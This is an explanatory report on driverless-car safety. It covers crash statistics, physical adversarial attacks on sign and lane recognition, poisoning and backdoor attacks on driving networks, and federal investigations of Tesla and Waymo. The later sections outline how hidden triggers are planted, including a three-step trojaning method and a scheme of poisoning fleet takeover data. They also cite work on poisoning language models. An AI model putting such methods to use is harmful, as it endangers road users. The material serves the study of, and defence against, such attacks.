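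Waymo says it evaluates each new software release separately before deployment, but it combines the results of successive releases in its crash record because dividing them would weaken the statistics. The combined record therefore supports the claim that Waymo's cars have been safe on average, but it does not prove that the latest release is as safe as the previous one.

### Crash records of driverless fleets

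Reporters in the 2010s lacked comparisons of how often driverless cars and human drivers crash. Waymo and the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research organisation funded by insurers, have since published such comparisons. The IIHS study is *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026).

| Study | Driverless miles | Type of crash | Compared with human drivers |
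| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Waymo, through June 2026 | 271.3 million | Serious injury or death | 95% fewer |
| Waymo, through June 2026 | 271.3 million | Any injury | 82% fewer |
| Waymo, through June 2026 | 271.3 million | Airbag deployment | 82% fewer |
| IIHS, 2021 to 2024 | About 50 million | Serious enough to report to police | 68% fewer |
| IIHS, 2021 to 2024 | About 50 million | Any injury | 81% fewer |

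The two results for injury crashes are close, which is good evidence because IIHS did its own analysis. It reviewed 736 crashes from several companies and judged that a reasonable person would have reported about 22% of them to the police. Smart Cities Dive reported that Waymo had 64 such crashes in driverless operation, or 1.28 per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers in the same areas. The reduction ranged from 76% in Phoenix to 35% in San Francisco, but in Austin, where the sample was small, Waymo's rate was 4% higher.

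These figures are much better evidence about injuries than takeover reports could be, but they are not conclusive about deaths. Waymo has nearly reached RAND's 275 million miles, but that threshold applies only to a record without deaths. The company reports fatal and serious-injury crashes together because it has not yet driven enough miles for a statistically significant result on deaths alone. It has had about 3 crashes in the combined category, compared with about 58 expected from the human benchmark.

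The comparison is also limited because it covers city streets but not motorways, and its benchmark includes drunk and distracted drivers. Many driverless cars carry no passengers, so fewer people are at risk in a crash. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, found that empty cars account for about 42% of the difference in how often driverless and human crashes injure someone. Waymo replies that its figures include injuries to people outside its cars and that airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside. The similar reduction in airbag deployments suggests that empty cars explain only part of the improvement.

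Jang's study covers every company that reports driverless crashes to NHTSA, but it compares types of crash instead of crash rates because only Waymo publishes its mileage. In the more serious rear-end crashes, driverless cars were hit from behind about eight times as often as they hit the vehicle ahead. Abrupt braking could produce the same pattern by causing more drivers to run into the car. The IIHS results make this explanation less likely, since Waymo's cars were hit from behind 40% less often than human drivers' cars.

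Company accounts remain a problem, as they were in the 2010s. Companies write the crash descriptions in the federal reports themselves. Jang used a language model to identify the striking vehicle from these descriptions. In 26 crashes, the recorded points of contact showed that the driverless car had hit the other vehicle, but the model identified the driverless car as the striking vehicle in only seven of them. A reporter relying on the descriptions could easily be misled in the same way.

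RAND was right that companies could not prove their cars' safety with test miles before launching them. The evidence on injuries came mostly from commercial service, when the public was already sharing the road with driverless cars. Articles that repeated the figure of 12.5 years of testing conveyed the scale of the problem, but that figure assumed a fleet of 100 cars. Reporters could more usefully have asked what evidence companies should provide before they expand.

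### Sensors on today's robotaxis

Waymo's taxis use cameras, radar and lidar, while Tesla has moved further towards cameras. Tesla made Autopilot rely more on radar four months after the Williston crash, but IEEE Spectrum's *Tesla Places Big Bet on Vision-Only Self-Driving* reported that version 9 of its Full Self-Driving software dropped radar. In 2019, Tesla predicted a million robotaxis within about a year. According to Contrary Research, it started a robotaxi service in Austin in June 2025 with 10 cars that relied on cameras alone.

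The launch shows that a company can operate a robotaxi service without lidar, which many articles had treated as essential, but not that such a service is as safe as one with lidar. Cost remains an argument for cameras, and Contrary Research cites a 2024 estimate of $400 per car for Tesla's sensors.

Waymo's record is evidence that a system with lidar can be much safer than human drivers, but it does not show how much lidar contributes, because Waymo also differs from Tesla in its maps, software and choice of routes. In Sahu and colleagues' simulated hazards, a policy with cameras, lidar and radar did no better than one with cameras alone, which suggests that extra sensors help only if the policy uses them well. Comparing the two services' crash rates would show which is safer overall, but IIHS could calculate a rate only for Waymo, because no other company provides its driverless mileage.

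## Altered signs and road markings that mislead the car

Self-driving cars, with or without lidar, use cameras to read signs and lane markings, which anyone can alter with tape, paint or stickers. Since 2017, researchers have found alterations that make a trained network classify a stop sign as a speed limit sign, or that lead a car towards the oncoming lane. Most sign attacks that work in a laboratory fail on cars people can buy, but some work every time.

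### Why a small change can alter the answer

To a computer, an image is a long list of numbers that record how bright each point is. A very simple network for recognising stop signs might multiply each number xᵢ by a weight wᵢ and add up the results:

score = Σ wᵢxᵢ

If the score is above zero, the answer is "stop". Suppose the image has 10,000 numbers between 0 and 1, and every weight is either 0.01 or −0.01. Changing one number by 0.01, too little for a person to notice, moves the score by 0.0001. If someone changes all 10,000 numbers by 0.01, up or down at random, most of the effects cancel out and the score typically moves by 0.01. If they instead raise the numbers with positive weights and lower the rest, the effects add up and the score moves by 1, a hundred times as much.

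Real networks have many layers, but they often respond to small changes in roughly this way. An attacker who doesn't know the weights can search for effective changes by trial and error. Tencent Keen Security Lab's *Experimental Security Research of Tesla Autopilot* (2019) describes such a search on the network that controlled a Tesla's automatic wipers. Barely visible changes to an image raised the network's rain score from 0.0113 to 0.8204. When the researchers loaded the altered image into the car's computer, the wipers started.

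On a real road, a camera may not pick up such faint changes, and an attacker can't alter everything in view. Attacks on signs and roads therefore use visible changes to a small area, which must still mislead the car as the distance, angle and light vary.

### Stickers on a stop sign

In *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification* (2017), Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues trained two networks to classify road signs. One learned 17 types of American sign and was 91% accurate on test images. The other learned German signs, with the stop signs replaced by American ones, and was 95.7% accurate. The researchers had full access to both networks and designed alterations to make each one classify a stop sign as a particular speed limit sign. They photographed the altered signs from 15 combinations of distance and angle, then filmed some of them from a car approaching at up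 to 20 mph and tested every tenth frame.

| Alteration to the stop sign | Network | Photographs giving the chosen speed limit | Video frames giving it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Printed poster covering the sign | American | 100% | 100% |
| Stickers resembling graffiti | American | 67% | – |
| Black and white stickers | American | 100% | 84.8% |
| Black and white stickers | German | 80% | 87.5% |

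The American network classified every unaltered sign correctly in these tests, so the alterations caused the errors. But its confidence was sometimes low. From one position, it scored the speed limit at 37% and the stop sign at 31%.

The researchers also cropped each image by hand so that it showed only the sign. When they cropped less carefully, the black and white stickers produced the chosen speed limit 70% of the time on the American network and 60% on the German one. The networks gave some wrong answer 90% and 100% of the time, respectively. A car must first use a detector to find the sign in the whole scene. *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* (2017) raised this objection in its title. Eykholt and colleagues replied that they had studied only classifiers, and that an improved version of their method had since fooled a detector. Fortune (2017)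 noted that they had not tested any commercial system.

A rule-based car has the same weakness if a trained network reads its signs, because a correct rule about stopping doesn't help when the network misclassifies a stop sign as a speed limit. But engineers can check the network's output. For example, they could write a rule that rejects a 45 mph limit on a red octagonal sign.

### Stickers that led a Tesla into the oncoming lane

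Keen Lab tested lane recognition on a Tesla Model S with 2018 software. The researchers first tried to hide a lane line from the car. They succeeded only with patches that a driver would probably notice, and concluded that the system was robust against this attack. They suspected that Tesla had trained it on many broken and partly covered lines.

Tencent Keen Security Lab then tested whether the car would accept false lane lines, since a system that is good at finding faint lines might do so. They put a few small stickers on the ground at a junction. The car, steering itself, followed them as if they continued its lane line and drove into the oncoming lane. The lab doesn't give a number of attempts or a success rate, so the test shows that the attack is possible but not how reliable it is.

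In this car, a trained network found the lanes, and separate control logic decided how to follow them. Keen Lab argued that the car should have recognised that the false lane led into oncoming traffic and ignored it. Engineers could add a rule for this because the software represents lanes explicitly.

According to The Drive, Tesla replied that the researchers had altered the physical environment around the car, and that drivers have to step in when Autopilot gets something wrong. A driverless taxi has nobody at the wheel to step in, and even in a car with a driver, this defence is weak if the driver isn't watching, as in Tempe, or has too little time. *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (2026) cites work by Sato and colleagues in which patches on the road made a lane-centring system leave its lane within a driver's reaction time.

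### Painted lines and end-to-end policies

An end-to-end policy may have no explicit representation of a lane or sign for engineers to check. In *Simple Physical Adversarial Examples against End-to-End Autonomous Driving Models*, Boloor, He and colleagues (2019) attacked two such policies in the CARLA simulator, one trained by imitation learning and the other by reinforcement learning. Both turned a camera image directly into steering, acceleration and braking.

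The researchers painted black lines on the simulated road, similar to the tyre marks that human drivers ignore. They varied the lines' position and angle on straight roads, left turns and right turns, in clear weather, rain and at sunset. For each pattern, they added up the steering angles from every frame where it was visible, then measured how far the car strayed from its lane and how hard it hit anything.

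Right turns were by far the most vulnerable, and driving straight was fairly safe. Two parallel lines caused worse errors than one. Some patterns misled both policies, although the imitation policy was less affected. Among 375 two-line patterns on a right turn, those that pulled the steering furthest to the left also tended to cause the hardest collisions.

To find out why, Boloor and colleagues worked out which parts of the image had most influenced the steering. With the lines present, the network's activity on a right turn resembled its activity on an ordinary left turn. *Attacking Vision-based Perception in End-to-End Autonomous Driving Models* (2019), a follow-up, explains that the network partly mistook the lines for the kind of kerb or barrier common on left turns. The policy then steered sharply left, which would have been correct at another junction. The steering angle alone doesn't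 reveal this mistake, whereas a rule-based car would at least have recorded a barrier that wasn't there.

These were simple policies with one camera each, but newer ones are also vulnerable. *Off the Rails* (2026) tested patches against four recent end-to-end planners on recorded scenes. In one recorded drive, a patch designed to cause collisions succeeded against all four, while a patch with a random texture left their collision rates unchanged. Like the arithmetic above, this difference suggests that a patch's pattern matters far more than its presence. The patches never made a planner leave the road or drive the wrong way. *Beyond Crash* (2026) describes a longer attack, in which another vehicle keeps misleading the car to divert it from its route. Its physical tests used a small model car.

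Many newer end-to-end systems also output the objects they have detected, but this only helps if the planned path depends on those objects. Cercola and colleagues found that Nvidia's model could detect an obstacle and still plan a path through it. The Decoder reports a similar failure in a driving system that can read text. A sign reading "Turn left" led it to begin a turn while pedestrians were crossing, even though it still recognised them. Checking its list of detected objects would not have revealed the problem. A hard constraint on the planned path could have stopped the turn, but only if it used the pedestrians' correct positions.

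### Rain, fog and flashing lights

A deliberate change usually does more harm than fog that alters the camera image by the same amount, because an attacker can target a network's weak points. But fog affects every car on the road, even when there is no attacker. *DeepTest* (Tian, Pei and colleagues, 2017) tested for such errors by adding artificial rain, fog and blur to camera images. Rain doesn't change a road's direction, so a large change in a network's steering counted as an error. The tests found thousands of errors in three of the best networks from a public driving competition.

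Training on more images of fog should reduce errors in fog, but it protects less against an attacker, who can search for the remaining weaknesses. Even for weather, tests need to cover moderate conditions as well as the worst ones, since Ghalan and colleagues found a network that steered worse in moderate fog than in thick fog.

Light can mislead a self-driving car by accident or in a deliberate attack. In *PaniCar*, Feldman, Shams and colleagues (2025) investigated why Teslas on Autopilot had hit parked emergency vehicles in 16 documented incidents. They used a Tesla Model 3's front camera to film a car fitted with red and blue emergency lights, then ran four widely used object detectors on the video. With the lights off, the detectors' confidence scores for the car stayed above 0.9. With the lights flashing, the scores fluctuated, and in three of the detectors they sometimes fell below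 0.4. In one pair of frames, the score dropped from 0.98 to 0.03. Detectors discard objects that score below a set threshold, so the software could briefly fail to detect the car. The effect was strongest in the dark.

Feldman and colleagues didn't have access to Tesla's own detector, and they acknowledge that the real crashes may have had other causes. NHTSA told them it knew of driver-assistance systems that had responded badly to flashing emergency lights. Tesla replied that its programme for rewarding people who report security flaws didn't cover deliberate changes to the environment. But the car has to handle flashing lights whether they come from an attacker or from an ambulance at a crash scene.

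Existing methods for removing glare made the images look better but barely improved detection, and they were too slow for driving. The researchers' system combines glare removal with a detector retrained on emergency lights. It raised average confidence by 0.20 on two detectors and ran at 30 to 50 frames a second.

### Tests on production cars

A common objection is that this research attacks networks in laboratories, while a moving car uses many images and several stages of software. *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* cites attacks that made a detector miss more than 70% of objects but had no effect on the complete driving system. The Drive argues that a car that misses a covered stop sign will still sense cross traffic and brake. That should prevent some crashes, but not if a building hides the other car until it is too late to brake. The Teslas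 at Williston and Delray Beach also failed to brake for lorries crossing in full view.

Early tests on real cars gave mixed results. In 2020 the security company McAfee used tape on a speed limit sign to mislead an older Tesla. Fortune (2020) reported that the trick worked only with a particular sequence of events, and that Mobileye's latest camera didn't show the same weakness.

The best evidence for the objection comes from *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, in which Wang, Xie and colleagues (2025) tried published attacks on four production cars from 2023 and 2024, driven at 5 mph. Of 30 combinations of attack and target, 28 failed and two worked every time. UC Irvine (2025) opened its announcement with the successes, saying that stickers could make cars miss real signs or detect signs that weren't there. Both accounts are accurate, but a reader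 of the announcement could easily overestimate how often the attacks work.

One reason for the failures is that many production cars keep a detected sign in memory until they have driven past it. Suppose stickers hide a stop sign in 90% of frames, the car takes 30 frames on its approach, and errors in different frames are independent. The chance of hiding the sign in all 30 is 0.9³⁰, or about 4%. The same memory makes false signs more dangerous. If a car mistakes an advertisement for a stop sign in 10% of frames, it has a 96% chance of doing so at least once in 30. Successive frames look alike, so the errors aren't independent, and a car may require several detections before it accepts a sign, but hiding a sign still requires errors in more frames than faking one does.

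In *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025) used an image generator to create pictures that resemble street art or logos but that sign detectors recognise as signs. They drove cars from two leading brands past the pictures, ten times for each arrangement. In 97% of runs, the car displayed a 5 km/h limit or a warning about children crossing. Only 21% of people shown the team's false stop signs thought they were real.

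These tests measured only what appeared on the car's display, not whether the car would brake. In a simulator, a picture of this kind made the car stop in all ten runs, while three older attacks never did. The older pictures worked only at close range, too late to affect the car's decisions. An unnecessary stop on a fast road could cause a rear-end collision. The claim that laboratory attacks fail on real cars is now too broad, though it holds much better for attacks that hide signs than for those that fake them.

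Altered lane markings have been tested less on production cars. *Beyond the Glow* used luminescent markers to mislead lane-detection networks, which failed about a third of the time at best and every time at worst. Its physical tests used a device running openpilot, comma.ai's driver-assistance software.

### Defences while driving

Using several types of sensor helps most against false or hidden obstacles. University of Florida's *Simple visual patterns can trick AI-powered vehicles and robots, UF research finds* (2026) describes how black and white stripes can make software misjudge the distance to an obstacle from camera images. Lidar or radar could catch that error, but neither can tell whether a sign says "stop", so they help little against altered signs. *Beyond Crash* also cites attacks that mislead cameras and lidar in consistent ways, so a check that only compares the two sensors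 would miss them.

A detailed map could correct the errors that other sensors can't. If it records a stop sign at a junction, the car can stop there even when stickers have disguised the sign. If it records the direction of each lane, the car can reject markings that lead into oncoming traffic. But at roadworks the signs and markings are meant to differ from the map, so a car that always follows the map will ignore a real temporary stop sign. Always following the cameras instead would remove the map's protection. It is usually safer to stop if either the map or the cameras show a stop sign, but an attacker can then hold up traffic with a false one.

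Comparing video frames over time involves a similar trade-off. Eykholt and colleagues expected cars to take a majority vote over several frames. Their stickers produced the wrong speed limit in 84.8% of frames, so the vote would usually be wrong too. A car that remembers every stop sign it detects, even briefly, would be harder to fool in this case but easier to fool with a false sign. Feldman and colleagues found that tracking objects from frame to frame didn't solve the problem of flashing lights either.

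Engineers can also try to filter out suspicious patterns before the network classifies the sign. Ma and colleagues tested three such filters against their false signs:

| Filter | False signs that still worked | Real signs still detected |
| --- | --- | --- |
| NAPGuard | 83% | 97% |
| SAC | 58% | – |
| NutNet | 44% | 4% |

NutNet stopped the most attacks, but it also removed nearly all the real signs. Almost every sign a car passes is real, so using NutNet would be far more dangerous than having no filter. The researchers also found that when they left the text out of their false stop signs, people recognised only 19% of them as stop signs, while the detector still accepted 82%. People relied mainly on the word, while the detector relied more on shape and colour, so a separate check for the word might catch many of these false signs. An attacker who knew about the check could try to fool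 it too.

### What UN Regulation 155 requires

*UN Regulation No. 155* (2025), published in the Official Journal of the European Union, makes cybersecurity a condition for approving a vehicle for sale. itemis' *UNECE R155* explains that a manufacturer must pass two assessments. It must first show that it has a system for finding, assessing and treating security risks throughout a vehicle's life, including after sale, and then that each type of vehicle is protected. According to VicOne's *UN R155 compliance*, the regulation has applied to all new vehicles in the European Union since July 2024 and to new types in Great Britain since June 2026. It covers cars, goods vehicles and some trailers, as well as light four-wheeled vehicles with higher levels of automation, according to the Vehicle Certification Agency's *Cyber Security and Software Updating*.

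Most of the threats it addresses involve access to a car's software or communications. In the same project as its sticker test, Keen Lab broke into the Tesla's computer and steered the car with a gamepad. Tesla could fix that vulnerability with a software update. Stickers on the road exploit what a network has learned, so there may be no single line of code to correct.

VicOne's *What is UN R155?* lists attacks on a vehicle's sensors among the threats that manufacturers must consider, and GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R155* (2023) records an amendment to improve the regulation's explanations and examples of spoofing. Manufacturers therefore have good reason to include altered signs in their risk assessments. But the regulation doesn't set a pass mark, such as the share of altered signs that a car must classify correctly, so buyers' protection depends on how thoroughly the manufacturer looks for such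 attacks and how strictly the approval authority checks its work. The United States isn't a party to the agreement under which countries apply the regulation, so the regulation doesn't bind companies that sell or operate cars only there.

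## Tampering with the data and corrections a car learns from

In data poisoning, an attacker influences the training of a car's network to create a new weakness and choose what triggers it. Someone who puts stickers on a stop sign, by contrast, can only exploit weaknesses the network already has. Data poisoning is specific to systems that learn, because whoever controls the recorded examples, rewards or takeovers partly controls how the car drives.

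Crude poisoning is easy to notice. *Security of Deep Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2022) gives the example of rewarding a car for driving on the wrong side of the road, which a single test drive would expose. A hidden trigger, also called a backdoor, is much harder to find. The car drives normally until a particular sticker, billboard or movement of traffic appears, and then does what the attacker chose.

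### A sign detector that passed its tests

*BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) considers a customer who pays an outside company to train a network and accepts it if it is accurate enough on private test images. A dishonest trainer can pass this test. The researchers trained a standard detector on about 8,600 photographs of American signs, along with altered copies of the stop signs. Each copy had a picture roughly the size of a Post-it note pasted onto the sign and was labelled as a speed limit sign. The network learned the real signs from the untouched photographs, and learned from the altered copies to classify a stop sign with the picture on it as a speed limit sign.

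| Trigger | Average accuracy on ordinary signs | Stop signs with the trigger classified as speed limits |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None (honest training) | 90.0% | – |
| Yellow square | 89.3% | 90.3% |
| Picture of a bomb | 87.1% | 94.2% |
| Picture of a flower | 90.2% | 93.7% |

The customer's test images contain no triggers, so they can't reveal the false rule. A careful customer might have suspected the bomb version, whose accuracy on speed limit signs fell from 88.3% to 76.3%. The flower version would have been harder to suspect, since its average accuracy was slightly better than the untampered network's. Gu and colleagues also stuck a real yellow Post-it on a stop sign near their office. The network classified a photograph of it as a speed limit sign with 95% confidence, but this was a single picture, not a test from a moving car.

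Retraining did not remove the network's response to the trigger. When the researchers retrained the last layers of a poisoned network on Swedish signs, it was 74.9% accurate on ordinary signs but 61.6% on signs with the trigger. For an unpoisoned network, the trigger lowered accuracy only from 72.7% to 70.2%. A company that downloads a network and adapts it to its own country may therefore get one that still responds to someone else's trigger.

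### A steering network that turned at a billboard

Liu, Ma and colleagues (2018), in *Trojaning Attack on Neural Networks*, showed that an attacker doesn't need the training data at all. The attacker downloads a published network, alters it and publishes it again. The attack has three steps:

1. Choose a unit inside the network that part of the image can strongly influence, and adjust that part until the unit responds strongly. The resulting pattern is the trigger.
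2. Make substitute training data by adjusting other images until the network gives each of its possible outputs with confidence.
3. Retrain the later layers on these images with and without the trigger, so that only the images with the trigger lead to the wrong output.

One of their targets was a network that steered a car in a simulator from Udacity, an online education company. The researchers trained the network to turn slightly right whenever it saw the trigger, a picture on roadside billboards. The squared steering error on ordinary images was 0.018 both before and after the attack, but with the trigger in view it was 0.393, and the car left the track. If these figures are averages per image, the typical error rose from about 0.13 to about 0.63, on a steering scale from −1 to 1. Preparing the attack took less than two hours of computing.

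In a rule-based car, the same attack would need a written instruction to steer right when the billboard appears. An engineer who compared the code with an earlier version could find the added lines and delete them to repair the car. Liu and colleagues point out that an analyst can learn something from reading a tampered program, whereas two versions of a network differ only in their numbers. Engineers can still detect a swapped network file by comparing its digital fingerprint with the original's, but that doesn't help if the original was trained on poisoned data. But an attacker may also disguise a change to written code among millions of lines, and a rule-based car can contain a poisoned sign detector.

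### Poisoned rewards and poisoned demonstrations

In *TrojDRL*, Kiourti, Wardega and colleagues (2019) poisoned the training of reinforcement learning policies on Atari video games. Their weaker attacker could change only the images and rewards a policy received, not its actions. The attacker added a small grey patch to some frames, then gave a reward of +1 if the policy chose the attacker's preferred action and −1 if it didn't. After the attacker poisoned 20,000 of 80 million frames (0.025%), the policies chose that action at least 99% of the time when the patch was present. In the bat-and-ball game Breakout, the poisoned policy lost a life after 26 frames on average with the patch present, compared with 723 for a normally trained policy. Without the patch, it lasted about as long as the normally trained policy, so ordinary play did not reveal the poisoning.

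A dishonest driver could do much the same to a car that learns from takeovers, by taking over whenever it brakes near a certain sticker and letting it drive on whenever it doesn't brake. But the 0.025% figure can't be assumed to hold for cars, because these games offer a few discrete actions and Kiourti and colleagues did not test continuous ones such as steering angles.

Imitation learning has the same weakness. In *Dataset Poisoning Attacks on Behavioral Cloning Policies*, Kalra, Datta and colleagues (2025) took recordings of a simple car-racing game and added a red patch to 5% of the frames in which the driver accelerated (2.31% of all frames). They left the recorded actions unchanged. A policy trained on this data accelerated in 96% of frames with the patch, compared with 31% for an unpoisoned policy. Without the patch, the average scores were almost the same, at 839 for the poisoned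 policy and 841 for the other.

The timing of the trigger mattered even more than its strength. Showing the patch in 100 random frames lowered the average score only from 833 to 795, since accelerating on a straight does no harm. When the researchers showed it only in frames where the policy would almost certainly have chosen another action, the score fell to −4,732.

### Triggers that look like ordinary traffic

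Since 2025, researchers have moved from coloured patches to triggers that would attract little attention on a street. In *Temporal Logic-Based Multi-Vehicle Backdoor Attacks against Offline RL Agents*, Chen, Feng and colleagues (2025) used the movements of other cars as the trigger. In one version, two cars pass the victim car at the same moment and it suddenly turns left. They poisoned 10% of the training data by changing the recorded actions and rewards. When the trigger appeared, the poisoned policies failed to complete 56% to 100% of simulated drives, depending on the trigger and the map. A policy trained on unpoisoned data failed on 0% to 23%.

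At first, a single passing car could also set off the turn, which would have exposed the attack. The researchers fixed this by adding drives with similar traffic and correct behaviour. They call the policies end-to-end, but the policies received a processed description of their surroundings from the simulator instead of camera images.

*BadDreamer* (2026) targets a driving world model. Poisoned training examples taught the model to omit a delivery rider in a yellow helmet from its predictions, so the planner had no predicted rider to avoid. The full attack succeeded in 86.2% of cases. A rider in blue triggered it in 24.6% of cases and a yellow bicycle in 31.4%. If an unpoisoned model rarely fails in such scenes, a test with many cyclists would probably reveal a problem.

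Attackers can use more kinds of trigger, including text, against vision-language driving models. *Multimodal Backdoor Attack on VLMs for Autonomous Driving* (2026) combines graffiti with wording in different languages, and *Natural Reflection Backdoor Attack on Vision Language Model for Autonomous Driving* (2025) uses reflections. The graffiti study measures how often a model gives the attacker's answer to questions about traffic, which doesn't show what a car would do. *Towards Stealthy and Effective Backdoor Attacks on Lane Detection* (2025) describes natural-looking triggers that make a detected lane disappear, shift or rotate.

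### Who could poison a fleet, and with how much data

Wayve once proposed a fleet that would learn from its drivers' takeovers, and Tesla now trains on recordings from customers' cars. Elon Musk said that version 12 of Full Self-Driving has no line of code that makes it stop at a stop sign and learns from these videos instead, InsideEVs reported. Customers can't add recordings directly to the training data, however. According to TechSpot, hundreds of workers in Utah review and tag the clips, including some in which a driver intervened at the last second.

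A driver can tamper with the training data by making false corrections, and an employee can do so by mislabelling clips. Chen and colleagues note that outside firms labelled some of the best-known driving datasets, so the person mislabelling clips may not work for the carmaker. *Robust Vision Systems for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) adds that an attacker could intercept the data on its way to the company.

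An attacker can also corrupt the training data by altering the street. Patel, Krishnamurthy and colleagues (2020), in *Bait and Switch*, simulated a car whose traffic-light classifier was being retrained in a new town. Electronic billboards beside some lights showed a dog when the light was green, a cat when it was red and a fish when it was yellow. People labelled the images honestly, but the network learned to use the animals as evidence of the light's colour. The attacker then swapped the pictures. With billboards at just 3 of the town's 37 lights, accuracy during the attack fell from 98% to 77%. With billboards at all 37, it fell to 34%, about the same as guessing among three colours.

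The amounts needed vary enormously between studies:

| Study | Task | Poisoned share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Kiourti and colleagues | Atari games | 0.025% of frames |
| Kalra and colleagues | Racing game | 2.31% of frames |
| *BadDreamer* | Predicting traffic | 2.5% or 5% of examples |
| Patel and colleagues | Traffic lights | 3 of 37 lights (8%) |
| Chen and colleagues | Simulated driving | 10% of training data |

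In the set of 11,162 Chinese takeover recordings that Ren and colleagues used, 2.31% would be about 260 recordings and 10% would be about 1,100. But the number of poisoned examples may matter more than their share. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), 50 to 90 poisoned examples were enough to make an attack on a language model succeed more than 80% of the time, whether the training set had 1,000 examples or 100,000. If driving networks behave similarly, collecting more data offers little protection. One customer making two false corrections a day at the same marked spot would produce 90 in 45 days, but the attack would work only if the company selected those clips and accepted them as good driving.

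No attack of this kind on a production car was publicly known as of December 2026. *Testing autonomous vehicles and AI* (2024) found no incident reported in the press or in earlier research. This is somewhat reassuring, but a hidden trigger that nobody has used yet would not have caused an incident.

### Poor corrections and hostile ones

Honest drivers are likely to make far more bad corrections than any attacker, but an attacker can concentrate them in one situation. Suppose a policy learns from 10,000 recordings of cars at stop signs, and in 200 of them the driver fails to stop. If those 200 are scattered at random, about 98% of the examples at any kind of sign still show a car stopping, and a policy that follows the majority will stop. But if an attacker arranges for all 200 to happen at signs with a yellow sticker, and no other signs have one, every example with a sticker shows a car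 driving through. The policy can then learn to drive through signs with a sticker while still stopping at all the others.

Honest errors become serious when many people make the same one, because they then change the car's everyday driving, though this also makes them visible in tests. Sometimes the company itself wants the behaviour. InsideEVs' *Tesla Autopilot Trainers Were Told To Ignore ‘No Turn On Red’ Signs* covers a Business Insider investigation based on interviews with 17 current and former Tesla workers. Some said they had instructions not to train the system to obey signs banning turns on red or U-turns. One former worker called this "a driver-first mentality", according to Quartz.

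Former labellers also told Reuters that they routinely saw clips of Teslas speeding under Full Self-Driving, and that engineers and managers treated this as a low priority, according to The Next Web (2026). Tesla says in *Article 39*, a safety submission for European approval, that its network imitates "high quality and safe driving from humans". It also asks for permission to exceed the detected speed limit in some cases to match surrounding traffic. These examples show how much depends on who decides which driving counts as good, even without sabotage. If a rule-based car were programmed to ignore a type of sign, a regulator could read that decision in the code.

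### What the defences miss

A company that tracks the source of each recording can remove everything a dishonest driver or supplier contributed and then retrain. Tracking doesn't identify which source is dishonest, however, and it would not have helped against Patel's billboards, because the cars, recordings and labels were all genuine.

Filtering looks for data that differ from the rest. *Autonomous Cyber Defense in Connected Vehicles* (2026) describes a system in which cars send updates to a shared attack detector. The system rejects updates that differ greatly from the majority and records where updates came from. This protection fails if an attacker controls too many of the cars or if the poisoned data look normal. Chen and colleagues tried a training method that limits the influence of abnormal examples, but the poisoned car still crashed every time. Smoothing the recorded movements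 of traffic worked better against one attack. It cut failures from 100% of drives to between 21% and 31% when the trigger made the car brake, but prevented none when the trigger made the car turn left. Human reviewers can catch a driver who brakes for no reason, but in Kalra's data they would find a small red patch and no wrong actions.

Engineers can also inspect the finished network. Kiourti and colleagues tried Neural Cleanse, a method that searches for small patterns that can force a particular output. It recovered something close to the real trigger when the attacker had chosen one action, but failed when the trigger caused random actions. *ODPure* (2026) proposes cleaning suspicious images before they reach an object detector, so the car can still use them. This is harder than protecting a simple classifier, because a poisoned detector can fail in ways other than mislabeling an object.

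A staged release, in which a company sends new software to a few cars before the rest, is good at catching poor corrections that affect everyday driving. It is weak against a hidden trigger because the attacker can wait until every car has the update before using it. Test drivers would encounter the trigger only by chance, and without it, Kalra's poisoned policy scored almost exactly as well as a clean one.

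A hard constraint on the planned path can limit the damage even if nobody finds the trigger. It could have kept Liu's simulated car on the track when the billboard appeared. It would not help if a poisoned sign detector reported a stop sign as a speed limit sign, unless the car also had a map showing the stop sign.

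## Tesla and Waymo under federal investigation in 2025 and 2026

Nobody has publicly documented sabotage of a production car's training, but ordinary mistakes by the two best-known driving systems trained by machine learning in the United States have led to federal investigations. In October 2025, NHTSA opened one investigation into Teslas that allegedly ran red lights and another into Waymo taxis that drove past stopped school buses. A Tesla owner has to watch the road while the company's Full Self-Driving software (FSD) drives, whereas Waymo's taxis carry passengers with nobody at the wheel. The Waymo case also shows what happened after a repair.

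### How Tesla's software learns from its customers

Since version 12, FSD has used a network trained on video of human driving instead of Tesla's hand-written driving code. Unlike Wayve's safety driver in 2018, a customer who takes over from FSD doesn't train the car on the spot. Engineers can retrain the network on clips that Tesla's workers have reviewed, then send the new version to the whole fleet. Because the network learns by imitating good driving, a takeover is probably most useful for showing which situations need better examples.

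If such a car runs a red light, engineers have no faulty line of code to correct. They can find or generate more examples of cars waiting at lights, retrain the network and test whether anything else has changed. They can also add a hand-written rule outside the network, like Mobileye's hard constraints, but the rule works only if the car detects that the light is red.

### Red lights and opposing lanes

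The Tesla investigation began on 7 October 2025 with NHTSA's *Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged* (2025). It covers every Tesla with FSD, an estimated 2,882,566 vehicles. NHTSA had identified 58 incidents, 44 from complaints and the rest from the media or from crash reports that companies must file. They included 14 crashes and 23 injuries, but no deaths.

| Alleged behaviour with FSD on | Complaints | Company crash reports | Media reports |
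| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Driving on at a red light, not stopping fully or showing the wrong signal on the display | 18 | 6 | 1 |
| Entering an opposing lane, crossing a double yellow line or trying to enter a road the wrong way | 18 | 2 | 2 |
| Going straight on from a turn-only lane or turning from a through lane | 6 | 4 | 1 |

Some complaints described more than one type of violation, so the rows overlap. In all six crash reports about red lights, the Tesla entered the junction against the light and then collided with other vehicles. Four of these crashes caused injuries. In at least some cases, the car appeared to stop completely before driving on. A car that stops first may have detected the red light, so a detection failure is not the only possible explanation. NHTSA did not state a cause.

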